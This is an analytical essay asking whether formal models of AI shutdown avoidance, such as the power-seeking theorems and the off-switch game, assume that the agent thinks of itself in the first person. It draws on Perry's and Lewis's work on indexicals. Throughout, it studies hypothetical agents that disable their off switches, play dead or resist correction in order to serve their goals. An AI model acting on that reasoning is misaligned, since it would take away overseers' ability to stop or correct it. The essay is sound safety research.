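# The absence of self-representation in formal power-seeking and off-switch results

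## First-person attitudes and the argument that agents will resist shutdown

An agent shows instrumental self-preservation when it avoids being shut down or destroyed because that would block some other goal. Writers on AI safety have argued since 2008 that capable machines will tend to behave this way, and in the mid-2010s some of them began to formalize the argument mathematically. The power-seeking theorems give conditions under which an agent does best by avoiding shutdown. The off-switch game is a two-player model in which a robot may act, defer to a human who can switch it off, or switch itself off.

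These models have symbols for an agent's possible situations, actions and payoffs, but none for the agent's thought of itself. People who jump out of the way of a car will usually explain that it was about to hit *them*, and it is hard to see how the explanation could work without that last word. Since the theorems are derived without representing such a thought, either instrumental self-preservation does not require one, or the models assume one without stating it.

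### Beliefs and desires about oneself

A *de se* attitude (Latin for "about oneself") is a belief or desire about oneself as oneself, of the kind one would express with "I". Dilip Ninan's *De Se Attitudes and Action* (2019) gives the examples of the belief that I am over five feet tall and the desire that I avoid harm. An impersonal attitude picks out the individual it is about by name or description, even when that individual is the one who holds it.

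The standard illustration comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry followed a trail of spilled sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose sack had torn. The trail got thicker with every lap. He eventually realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and straightened the sack.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But he did not yet have the belief he would have put as "I am making a mess", and only that belief explains why he stopped. Replacing "I" with a name or a description does not help. "John Perry is making a mess" explains the stop only if Perry also believes that he is John Perry, which he would again express using "I". Similarly, a man who believed he was de Gaulle would stop on learning that de Gaulle was making a mess. As for descriptions,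 Perry might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store. "I am making a mess" would still be true, even though his belief about the bearded philosopher would be false.

A variant with mirrors is the most relevant to machines. Suppose Perry sees his own reflection, mistakes it for another customer, and concludes that the man in the mirror is making a mess. Perry now has a true belief about Perry, formed by looking at him, and it makes him walk faster. Beliefs about time raise the same difficulty. A professor who has known all morning that the meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*.

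David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, separated the two kinds of attitude more sharply. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, one living on its tallest mountain and the other on its coldest. Neither knows which of the two he is, and since they already know every fact about the world, this missing knowledge must be of another kind. Lewis made the same point about desire. The gods may want their world to be exactly as it is and yet not care which of them they are. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting the world to be any different.

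Daniel Nolan argues in *Selfless Desires* (2005) that desires can also leave out the desirer altogether. He is disagreeing with Lewis, who treated every desire as a desire to have some property oneself. Nolan would prefer his parents to have lived happily together rather than to have died horribly, even in a world where he was never born. This preference ranks outcomes in which he does not exist, so it differs from wanting to *live in* a world where his parents were happy. A goal can be selfless in this sense if it is "that there be coffee on the desk", but not if it is "that I bring the coffee".

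Philosophers still disagree about how much of this concerns action. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintained that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant in 1979. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that explanations of action need first-person thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes their argument.

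### The informal argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built the argument around a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he counted a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever its internal design. Once someone turns a chess robot off, it plays no more chess, so actions that lead to shutdown score very low by the robot's own measure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used fetching coffee as the example instead, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats his line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

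Spelled out for a coffee robot, the argument runs as follows.

1. The robot has a goal that lies some way in the future: that there be coffee on the desk.
2. From the actions open to it, the robot selects the one with the best expected result for that goal.
3. If the robot is off, coffee is less likely to reach the desk.
4. The robot's own predictions include the fact in step 3.
5. One of the open actions, such as disabling the off switch, makes shutdown less likely, and it gains more for the goal than it costs.
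6. Unless some other action does better still, the robot disables the switch.

The argument depends heavily on step 5, which can easily be false. For example, a robot one second from setting down the cup gains almost nothing by guarding its switch. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) accordingly claims only that agents would care about their survival to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) likewise describes such drives as tendencies that operate unless something explicitly contradicts them.

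The first-person thought seems to enter at step 4. Step 3 is a fact about a certain machine, and anybody can state it. At step 4 the robot uses that fact in its own choice, and for this it apparently has to register that the system facing shutdown is *me*. Russell's slides for a 2020 lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, state this reasoning in the first person: "I can't fetch the coffee if I'm dead", therefore I must disable my off switch. His wording is less definite in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where he wrote that a machine will resist because it "knows that it will fail if it is switched off". The second "it" in that phrase can stand for a de se thought or for an impersonal one about a machine that happens to be the knower. Lewis, following Hector-Neri Castañeda, had noticed the same ambiguity in the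 sentence "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire", since an editor could know that the editor of *Soul* was a millionaire without knowing that he himself was one.

Perry's mirror example shows how an agent could fail to resist shutdown. Suppose the robot is unit R7 of a fleet, and a corridor camera shows it a technician reaching for R7's switch. Nothing in its memory links "R7" with the unit that is watching. It plans to bring the coffee and expects to succeed, and R7's fate has no bearing on the plan, so it does nothing. Once it registers that R7 is the unit whose movements it is planning, it has a reason to intervene.

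The robot could also get that reason without any thought about itself. Suppose it predicts, from delivery records, that R7 is the unit that will bring the coffee. It then has grounds to protect R7, and so would unit R8, if R8 had the same goal and the same records. Much therefore depends on how one words the goal and the prediction. Omohundro's usual wording already refers to the agent. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) addresses the machine as "you": if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means that you play none, you should try to stay on. That goal requires the machine itself to play, whereas any unit could put coffee on the desk.

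None of the six steps includes a desire to survive for its own sake, and the proponents say so. Bostrom notes that designers could build agents that place no final value on their own survival, meaning that the agents would value it, if at all, only for what it helps to achieve. Russell writes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that death is not bad in itself for a coffee-fetching robot, and that the robot's tendency to avoid it does not come from instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that is indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, but must still avoid death when death would defeat its goal.

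One can check this by changing how shutdown affects the goal. If R8 stands ready to deliver the coffee just as reliably, step 3 is false and R7 has no reason left to guard its switch, whereas a creature that wanted to live would still guard it. Omohundro mentions a "perverse" goal, turning yourself off, for which the argument fails outright, and Bostrom observes that software able to make exact duplicates of itself may have little use for preserving any particular one. Omohundro did expect copies to keep protecting themselves to some extent, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The motive is still the goal, but each copy has a special reason to protect the system whose intentions it knows best, and it could hardly act on that reason without some way of telling which system that is.

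### A three-state decision process

The power-seeking theorems replace the robot's reasoning with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount rate. The states are the situations that can arise. The actions available to the agent may vary from state to state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. Russell writes the reward as R(s, a, s′), the immediate payoff for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and values a sequence of states by the sum of its rewards, possibly discounted over time. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, and one two steps away counts for 0.81.

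For example, a robot can be in one of three states. In Threatened, a technician's hand is on the robot's switch. In Running, the robot delivers one cup of coffee per step. In Off, it does nothing.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | block | Running | 0 |
| Threatened | wait | Running or Off, with probability ½ each | 0 |
| Running | fetch | Running | 1 |
| Off | idle | Off | 0 |

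Off is a terminal state, meaning that no action can leave it, and modellers often represent shutdown this way. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or history. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected total or average reward; this example uses the discounted total. The robot's choice matters only in Threatened. Once the robot is in Running, its discounted rewards are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sum to 10, and Off is worth 0. Blocking leads to Running one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5. The optimal policy therefore blocks, and it would still block if blocking carried any penalty smaller than 4.5.

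The robot's preference for blocking the switch is shutdown avoidance, which means behaviour that keeps a system out of the shutdown state, whatever produces it. The preference arises even though Off carries no penalty. If a second robot takes over the deliveries whenever the first is off, Off also earns 1 per step, blocking and waiting are both worth 9, and the preference disappears. If only Off earns the reward, waiting is worth 4.5, blocking is worth nothing, and the optimal policy leaves the switch alone. Terminal states can be highly desirable, as in Russell's example of backgammon, where all the winnings arrive on entering a terminal state.

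The same table also fits a different story. A clerk stands by a coffee machine while a technician reaches for its plug. The clerk can block the technician or wait. While the machine runs, the clerk carries a cup to the desk at every step; once it is off, there is no coffee to carry. The numbers are identical and the optimal policy still blocks, but the clerk is protecting a piece of equipment, whereas the robot was preventing its own shutdown. The two stories differ in self-location, which is the fact of which thing in the world the agent is, whether or not the agent represents this fact. No probability or reward in the table specifies it. The modeller does so by deciding whose movements "block", "wait" and "fetch" stand for.

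### Two readings and three claims

If optimal policies avoid shutdown in a model with no first-person element, then on one reading, self-preservation as a means to a goal needs no first-person attitudes. A goal, a reliable forecast and an action that protects the switch are enough. On the opposing reading, the models assume such attitudes without stating them. Perry had to find out that the torn sack was his own, but the robot in the table has no such discovery to make, because the modeller has already attached the right actions to the right machine.

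Three claims are easy to run together in this dispute:

- *The agent has no self-representation.* A self-representation is a part of an agent's internal state that stands for that agent. This is a claim about a particular system, and testing it means studying that system.
- *The model contains no symbol for a self-representation.* This is a claim about notation, and for the three-state example a glance at the table confirms it.
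- *The behaviour needs no self-representation.* This is a claim about what it takes to produce shutdown avoidance, in one environment or in general.

We can infer little about the agent from the lack of a symbol, because an MDP leaves out how an agent arrives at its policy. A robot could carry out the optimal policy above by following instructions on a card: block when Threatened, fetch when Running, and idle when Off. Another robot could carry out the same policy by planning with a detailed model of its own body and wiring, and the MDP would be the same for both.

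The robot that follows the card avoids shutdown even though nothing written on the card stands for the robot, so shutdown avoidance needs no self-representation in this one environment. It is less clear how far that result extends. Whoever wrote the card knew which robot would carry it and which switch "block" would protect. A robot that had to write its own card, in a building full of similar robots and switches, would need a source for that information.

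## How optimal policies avoid shutdown in a Markov decision process

The coffee robot blocks the technician because Running earns reward and Off earns none. With other rewards it would leave the switch alone, so the example gives no general reason to expect shutdown avoidance. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) keeps the environment fixed and varies the reward. It proves that in many environments with a shutdown state, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid that state.

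Turner and colleagues presented the result in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They were responding to, among others, researchers who attributed worries about power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism. They argued that the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the environment's graph of states and actions, so an agent can show it without any human-like instinct.

### Visits, value and POWER

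The theorems begin with finite sets of states and actions and the transition probabilities, which together form an MDP without rewards. Any reward function can then be added, assigning each state a number that the agent collects whenever it is there. A state is a *1-cycle* if at least one action leads straight back to it, so that the agent can stay there. It is terminal if every action leads straight back to it. By this definition, Running and Off were both terminal states in the coffee robot's table, since the only action in Running, fetching, led back to Running.

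For a given starting state and policy, the *visit distribution* lists how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that starts in a terminal state has a discounted visit count of 10 for that state and 0 for every other, whatever its policy. Where the agent has a choice, different policies produce different lists. A policy's value is the sum of each entry in its list multiplied by the reward of that state.

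Turner and colleagues ignore lists that could never be uniquely best. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the better one.

They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions. For a given state, one works out the best value that the agent could get from there under each reward function, and takes the mean. Two corrections follow. The agent has no control over the reward of the state it is already in, so this reward comes off. The totals also grow without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so a scaling factor keeps them finite. The result is a quantity that Turner and colleagues write in capitals:

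POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of an optimal policy starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state collects that state's reward forever, and the reward is ½ on average, so the state has POWER ½. If an agent can instead either stay in its current state or move to a neighboring state and stay there, it can choose the larger of two random rewards. The larger reward is ⅔ on average, so the agent's current state has POWER ⅔. The more states an agent can choose to stay in, the higher the best reward among them is likely to be.

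These figures depend on the assumed distribution. If only the terminal state ever carried a reward, that state would have the greatest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore had to define what it means for terminal states to *usually* have less.

### What "most reward functions" means

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of a Pac-Man game that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives to eat a cherry or an apple. If death has a reward of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, dying is optimal. Swapping the rewards of death and the cherry makes eating the cherry optimal. Of the six ways to assign the three rewards to the three outcomes, four give the 10 to a fruit and so make survival optimal.

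The set of all such rearrangements is the reward function's *orbit*. Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for most reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. They compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot. Members that favour neither option are not counted, and a tie is enough. The claim covers even the orbit of a reward function that the designers know exactly, but it does not establish which option, if either, that particular function favours.

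The main theorem, 6.13, concerns average reward, where only the long run matters. Each list now records the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so passing through a state once makes no difference. The theorem compares two sets of these lists. It assumes that some swapping of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger, and that neither set shares a state with any worthwhile long-run option outside the two. Under these assumptions, at least as many members of every orbit place the best long-run option in the larger set as in the smaller.

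Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single 1-cycle. If an agent could settle in that 1-cycle or in another one, then for most reward functions the optimal policies do not end up in the first. If there are at least two alternatives, they have a strict majority in some orbits.

An agent may still pass through a 1-cycle on its way to another state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. It will tend not to stay there forever, but it may well cross that spot. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so it must never enter one if it is to end up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues mention shutdown only at this point in the argument, where they conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when it is a terminal state.

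### A fork with four resting states

A small example shows how the counting works.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | press | Shutdown |
| Start | continue | Hub |
| Hub | go to A, B or C | A, B or C |
| Shutdown, A, B, C | any | the same state |

Once the agent reaches Shutdown, A, B or C, it stays there. It spends at most two steps in Start and Hub, so their rewards don't affect the long-run average. The average-optimal policy therefore leads to whichever of the four states it can stay in has the highest reward.

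Suppose the four resting states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the 4 in 6 of the 24 orders. Pressing is therefore average-optimal in a quarter of the cases, and continuing is average-optimal in the other 18. A full orbit in Turner and colleagues' sense also moves rewards to and from Start and Hub. With six different rewards, there are 720 rearrangements, and Shutdown has the highest of the four resting rewards in 180 of them, again a quarter.

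The general proof pairs each order in which Shutdown has the highest reward with one in which A does, by swapping the rewards of Shutdown and A. After the swap, A is the best state to stay in, so the agent continues. Repeating the swap restores the original order, so two different orders can never become the same one. Each of the 6 orders with Shutdown highest therefore has its own partner with A highest. Swapping with B and C gives two more sets of partners, so the orders in which the agent continues outnumber the others here by three to one.

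Using the long-run average matters because Shutdown is one step from Start, while A is two steps away. Suppose Shutdown gives a reward of 0.95 per step, A gives 1, and every other state gives 0. At a discount rate of 0.9, pressing has a discounted return of 8.55 and continuing has 8.1, so pressing is optimal. Maximizing only the long-run average would instead favor continuing.

In this example continuing also leads to more POWER, since Hub offers the best of three random rewards (¾ on average) and Shutdown offers only one (½). But an action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal less often than the alternative. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one branch gives access to three resting states and the other to two of the same three. The first branch has more POWER (¾ against ⅔), but it is a longer route to the two shared states, so it is optimal only a third of the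 time.

### Renaming the shutdown state

In *danger of suggestive terminology*, published on his website, Turner lists "power-seeking", "agents" and "optimal" among the terms that can distort people's thinking about AI. He quotes an old piece of advice for programmers tempted to call a program's main loop "understand". They should call it G0034 instead and see whether they can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

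We can apply the same test to the fork by renaming Shutdown "Locked Library" and making the agent a traveller. At Start, she can enter a library whose door locks permanently behind her, or go to a railway station, formerly Hub, and take a one-way train to one of three towns. She is alive and well in the library and in all three towns.

The rewards at Start and the station still don't affect the long-run average. The library still has the highest of the four rewards in 6 of the 24 orders, and swapping its reward with a town's still turns each of these into an order that favours the town. The proof is unchanged, but its conclusion is now that most reward functions make it optimal to stay out of the library.

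The highest reward also falls on A in 6 of the 24 orders, so the optimal policy avoids A exactly as often as it avoids Shutdown. Corollary 6.14 holds for any resting place that has alternatives. The agent avoids losing options, and Shutdown is special only because it has a branch to itself, so the agent gives up the other three resting places by taking a single action.

The formal agent also keeps acting after shutdown. Its policy covers Shutdown like any other state, and every action it chooses there leads back to Shutdown. At every step the agent collects that state's reward, which the modeller can set at any level. In the 6 orders that favour pressing, the agent presses to collect this reward for ever.

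*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) defines shutdown just as broadly. It represents shutdown by a set of "safe states", which count as shutdown because the agent cannot leave them. The agent may have switched itself off, handed control to humans for the rest of the run, or taken any other irreversible action. The paper also describes a policy that "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles a safe one but has an exit. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment by the paper's measure, yet it can turn a policy that reliably shuts down into one that never does.

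The theorems can still apply to real shutdowns. A machine can do less when it is off, and if its goal concerns the outside world, this is a real loss of options. But in the proof, being switched off is no different from any other dead end, and there is no premise about how the agent thinks of the thing that is switched off. This favours the view that an agent can preserve itself as a means to its goal without having first-person attitudes. A defender of the opposite view can reply that the options belong to a particular agent, which the modeller has already chosen.

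### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems are seldom optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli examined how much of the result holds without that assumption. They found that the important property is *retargetability*. A decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function, is retargetable away from shutdown if some fixed rearrangement of the settings always turns a preference for shutdown into a preference for the alternatives. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same settings twice, then in every orbit the settings that favor the alternatives outnumber those that favor shutdown by at least n to one. The fork has three such rearrangements, which swap shutdown with A, with B and with C.

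Maximising reward and picking a final outcome at random, ignoring the rewards, are both retargetable procedures. In the fork, the random procedure would end in Shutdown a quarter of the time, which is also the proportion of reward orders that make Shutdown optimal. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. The theorem covers both this procedure and the random one, although neither has a goal or a representation of itself. Their tendency to avoid shutdown means only that most of the available outcomes are not shutdown.

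The choice does have to be between *outcomes* rather than between actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible opening actions. Suppose all of them except climbing down the ladder lead to death. A player who picks an opening action at random will die four times in five, but one who picks a final outcome at random and then finds a way to reach it will usually climb down, because most outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Driving to a destination requires finding a route, and if self-representation plays a part in shutdown avoidance, this route-finding is a likely place for it.

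Learning algorithms also differ in how well they find routes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so changing the reward could not retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore explores far more effectively and can probably be retargeted this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will tend more strongly to stay switched on.

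Counting reward functions also does not show which goals training will produce. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and an agent may not learn the one they chose. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When the coin was somewhere else in a later test, the agent ran to the end and ignored the coin.

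Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down. The rewards of states that never came up in training can take any value without contradicting what the agent did in training, so the swapping argument applies to them. Unlike in Turner and colleagues' model, the agent visits the shutdown state and collects its reward only once, while it can return to other states repeatedly. If the discount rate is high enough that, for n of these other states, the repeated visits count for more than a single visit, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

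In the fork, at a discount rate of 0.9, going to A and staying there counts as 9 discounted visits, while going to Shutdown counts as 1. The same is true of B and C, so n is 3 and the theorem guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown in at least ¾ of the orders in which the rewards can be assigned. If one resting state has a reward of 1 and all other states have 0, the share is exactly ¾, since the agent chooses Shutdown only when Shutdown has the reward. If the resting states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Hub has 0, the agent avoids shutdown in every order, because a single reward of 4 is worth less than nine rewards of 3. If the agent were also rewarded for the time it spends switched off, it would avoid shutdown in only three quarters of these orders.

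Krakovna and Kramar's result requires, among other things, that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are not negative, and that the new situation does not lead back to any state seen in training. They also assume that the learned goal is drawn at random from the goals compatible with training. This assumption plays the same role as the equal weight given to each goal in Turner and colleagues' definition, but applies to a smaller set of goals.

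### Objections to counting

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the theorems instead suggest that an agent would resist being switched off, which matters mainly as an answer to people who say that we could always switch off a dangerous system. An agent that seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense could be putting itself in the best position to benefit humanity, or to drink green tea. This objection does not affect the result about shutdown.

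Thorstad also points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. He has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the case for shutdown resistance is incomplete until someone specifies how agents balance conflicting goals. In an MDP, a single reward function ranks everything the agent could do, so that balance is already specified. The objection applies to conclusions drawn from the model about real systems, where staying on may conflict with other things the system values.

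His second objection uses an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. Every state in the network leads to every other, and none leads out. Each is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that for most reward functions it is optimal to enter Dreamland and stay there. For example, if the fork's Shutdown becomes a Dreamland of five states, each of which the agent can rest in, there are eight resting states in total, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in five cases out of eight.

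If most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could deal with shutdown avoidance by building a Dreamland and telling the agents about it. A more natural answer is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this answer, but accepting it means giving up the argument from counting states. If five dream states deserve no more weight than one, it is unclear why A, B and C should deserve three times as much weight as Shutdown.

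A more realistic change to the fork causes the same problem. Suppose the console has three buttons whose only effect, once the machine is off, is to change a display showing which was pressed last. The formal agent goes on acting after shutdown, so it can still press them. Shutdown is now three states, one for each reading of the display, and shutting down is optimal for as many reward functions as continuing is. Most people would say the machine is just as shut down as before. A real machine that was off could not press the buttons, but to represent this the modeller has to add an assumption about what the agent can do when it is off.

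Unlike renaming the state, these examples change the count while describing nearly the same situation. The strength of the tendency to avoid shutdown therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities and on whether the agent's reward function is likely to distinguish between them.

Thorstad's third objection is that rearrangements of an agent's values are "motivationally inert", meaning that they are little help in predicting what the agent will do. An agent acts on the values it has, so the number of rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values instead. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it is not plausible that he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and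 murder to the options produces many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent that learned its values from reasonably good training may have been unlikely to acquire most of the rearranged ones.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats counting rearrangements equally as a way to express ignorance about what an agent wants. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another, so any assignment of values is as likely as its rearrangements. Tarsney uses decision trees with arbitrary values on the final outcomes, which avoids some of the special assumptions of MDPs. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that options often cannot be ranked by power without information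 about what the agent wants. He expects the idea to be more useful for predicting agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Tarsney's defence works for an ignorant observer, but the developers of a system are not ignorant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although avoiding the bad members may be hard. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the doctoral dissertation that includes both sets of theorems, goes further and suggests that a deployed agent "would very probably resist correction". A count of reward functions cannot support that claim without evidence about which goals training tends to produce. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly holds that the recent criticisms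 change what proponents of the safety concern have to show empirically, without dissolving the concern itself.

### Optimality and full observability

Two other limits matter at least as much for the question of self-representation. The original theorems are about optimal policies, whether or not anything could find them. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy has the reader pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. They also describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions, of which exactly one leads to each of two valuable states. An optimal policy takes the right action immediately, while an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find it.

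In a building full of identical robots, the optimal policy for R7 protects R7's switch if doing so earns the most reward. The theorem applies even if R7 has not found out which switch is its own, just as the lottery policy is optimal even if the reader has not found out the winning number. A real robot might be able to find the right switch only by representing itself, but a theorem about optimal policies would not show this. Turner and Tadepalli's extension drops the requirement of optimality but still assumes that the procedure can be redirected from one outcome to another, and a robot that keeps guarding the wrong switch may not meet that condition.

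The models of Turner and colleagues are also fully observable, so the policy receives the true state as its input. They acknowledge that most real tasks are not like this. Gunter and colleagues note that under full observability a policy's input would always show whether it was being tested or had been deployed, which is awkward for safety testing. They add that a standard MDP can nearly replicate the dynamics of a partially observable one, so the restriction is less severe than it looks. But the modeller still has to decide what the agent might be uncertain about, and the model will include uncertainty about which robot the agent is only if the modeller adds it.

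Perry could make his mistake in the supermarket because he saw the trail of sugar without knowing whose cart it came from. In a fully observable version, the state would specify that the torn sack was in the cart the policy controlled. If the reward were for a clean floor, an optimal policy would stop that cart at once.

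## How the off-switch game treats the robot's own shutdown

In the power-seeking theorems, nobody decides whether to switch the agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a game between a robot and a human who can press its off switch. The robot can disable the switch, and they asked when it would leave the switch alone. They found that the robot has a reason to do so if it is unsure what the human wants and the human is reasonably good at choosing whether to switch it off.

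### Three moves and one payoff

The robot, R, is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for the human, H. R moves first. It can act at once and bypass H, for example by disabling the off switch. It can propose the action to H and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off.

The action is worth some amount U to H, which may be negative. H knows U, whereas R has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Any outcome in which R is off is worth 0. R aims to maximise H's utility, so the same payoffs apply to both players:

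| R's move | If H would press | If H would allow |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | U |
| act | U | U |
| switch off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If R waits, a rational H allows the action only when it is good for her, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. R therefore does best by waiting.

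Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait by Δ, the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over R's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that H allows an action worth U. In the example, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4, which is the expected harm that H prevents, since a loss of 10 would otherwise occur with probability 0.4.

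Theorem 1 covers every distribution of U. If H is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever R assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. Even a very confident R therefore waits. If the action had a 0.99 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.01 probability of being worth −10, the expected value of acting would be 9.8 and that of waiting would be 9.9.

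Corollary 1 states that if R is certain of U, waiting is optimal if and only if H is rational. Even with a rational H, waiting only ties with the best alternative. If R knows that U is 2 and H wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and acting is worth 2, so R bypasses the switch. If R knows that U is −2 and H wrongly allows the action one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 and switching off is worth 0, so R switches itself off.

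### A coin in place of the human

H's decision is useful to R only because it depends on U. Suppose a fair coin replaces H and presses the switch on heads. Waiting is then worth half of 2, or 1, so R acts. A biased coin that presses 40 per cent of the time, as often as the rational H did, raises the value of waiting only to 1.2. Waiting for this coin would leave R as likely to end up off as waiting for H. R still waits for H and bypasses the coin, because H presses when the action would be harmful, whereas the coin is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

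Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike. For normally distributed beliefs, they split Δ into a gain from the connection between H's choice and U, and the loss R would expect if the presses were random. In the example above, random presses 40 per cent of the time would reduce Δ by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The connection with U, measured by the covariance between U and H's allowing the action, adds 4.8, so Δ is 4. With the biased coin there is no such gain, and Δ is −0.8. They describe a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car as an example of a human from whose presses R would learn very little. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch.

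### Where the robot occurs

In the formal game, the label R marks which player moves and whose beliefs the probabilities describe. Those beliefs are about U, the action's utility to H. The payoff is H's utility, and R's conduct affects it only through whether the action happens. "Off" is worth 0 whether R or H causes it, and a completed action is worth U whether H allowed it or R disabled the switch first.

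*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth's philosophical critique of the game, uses an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant, Rob, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks her first, she approves with probability 0.6, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, Rob doesn't book, so asking is worth 18 on average. These figures are the same whether Rob responds to a refusal by waiting for her next request or by switching off for good, because the game ends after one decision. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, accordingly treat the game as a model of any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human.

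### The robot's reasoning without "I"

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write out R's reasoning in the first person. R reasons that if H "doesn't switch me off", the action must be good for H, "and I'll get to do it". If H does switch R off, R concludes that the action must be bad for her, so it is good that R won't be allowed to do it.

One might state the argument impersonally. If R waits, H presses the switch when the action is bad for H and lets it happen when it is good, so H gets the better of the two outcomes either way.

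We can check whether the rewriting loses anything by going through the proof of theorem 1.

1. If R waits, a rational H allows the action when U is 0 or more and presses the switch when U is below 0.
2. The action happens if H allows it and does not happen if she presses.
3. Waiting therefore pays U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. Whatever U is, this is at least as much as acting pays (U) and at least as much as switching off pays (0).
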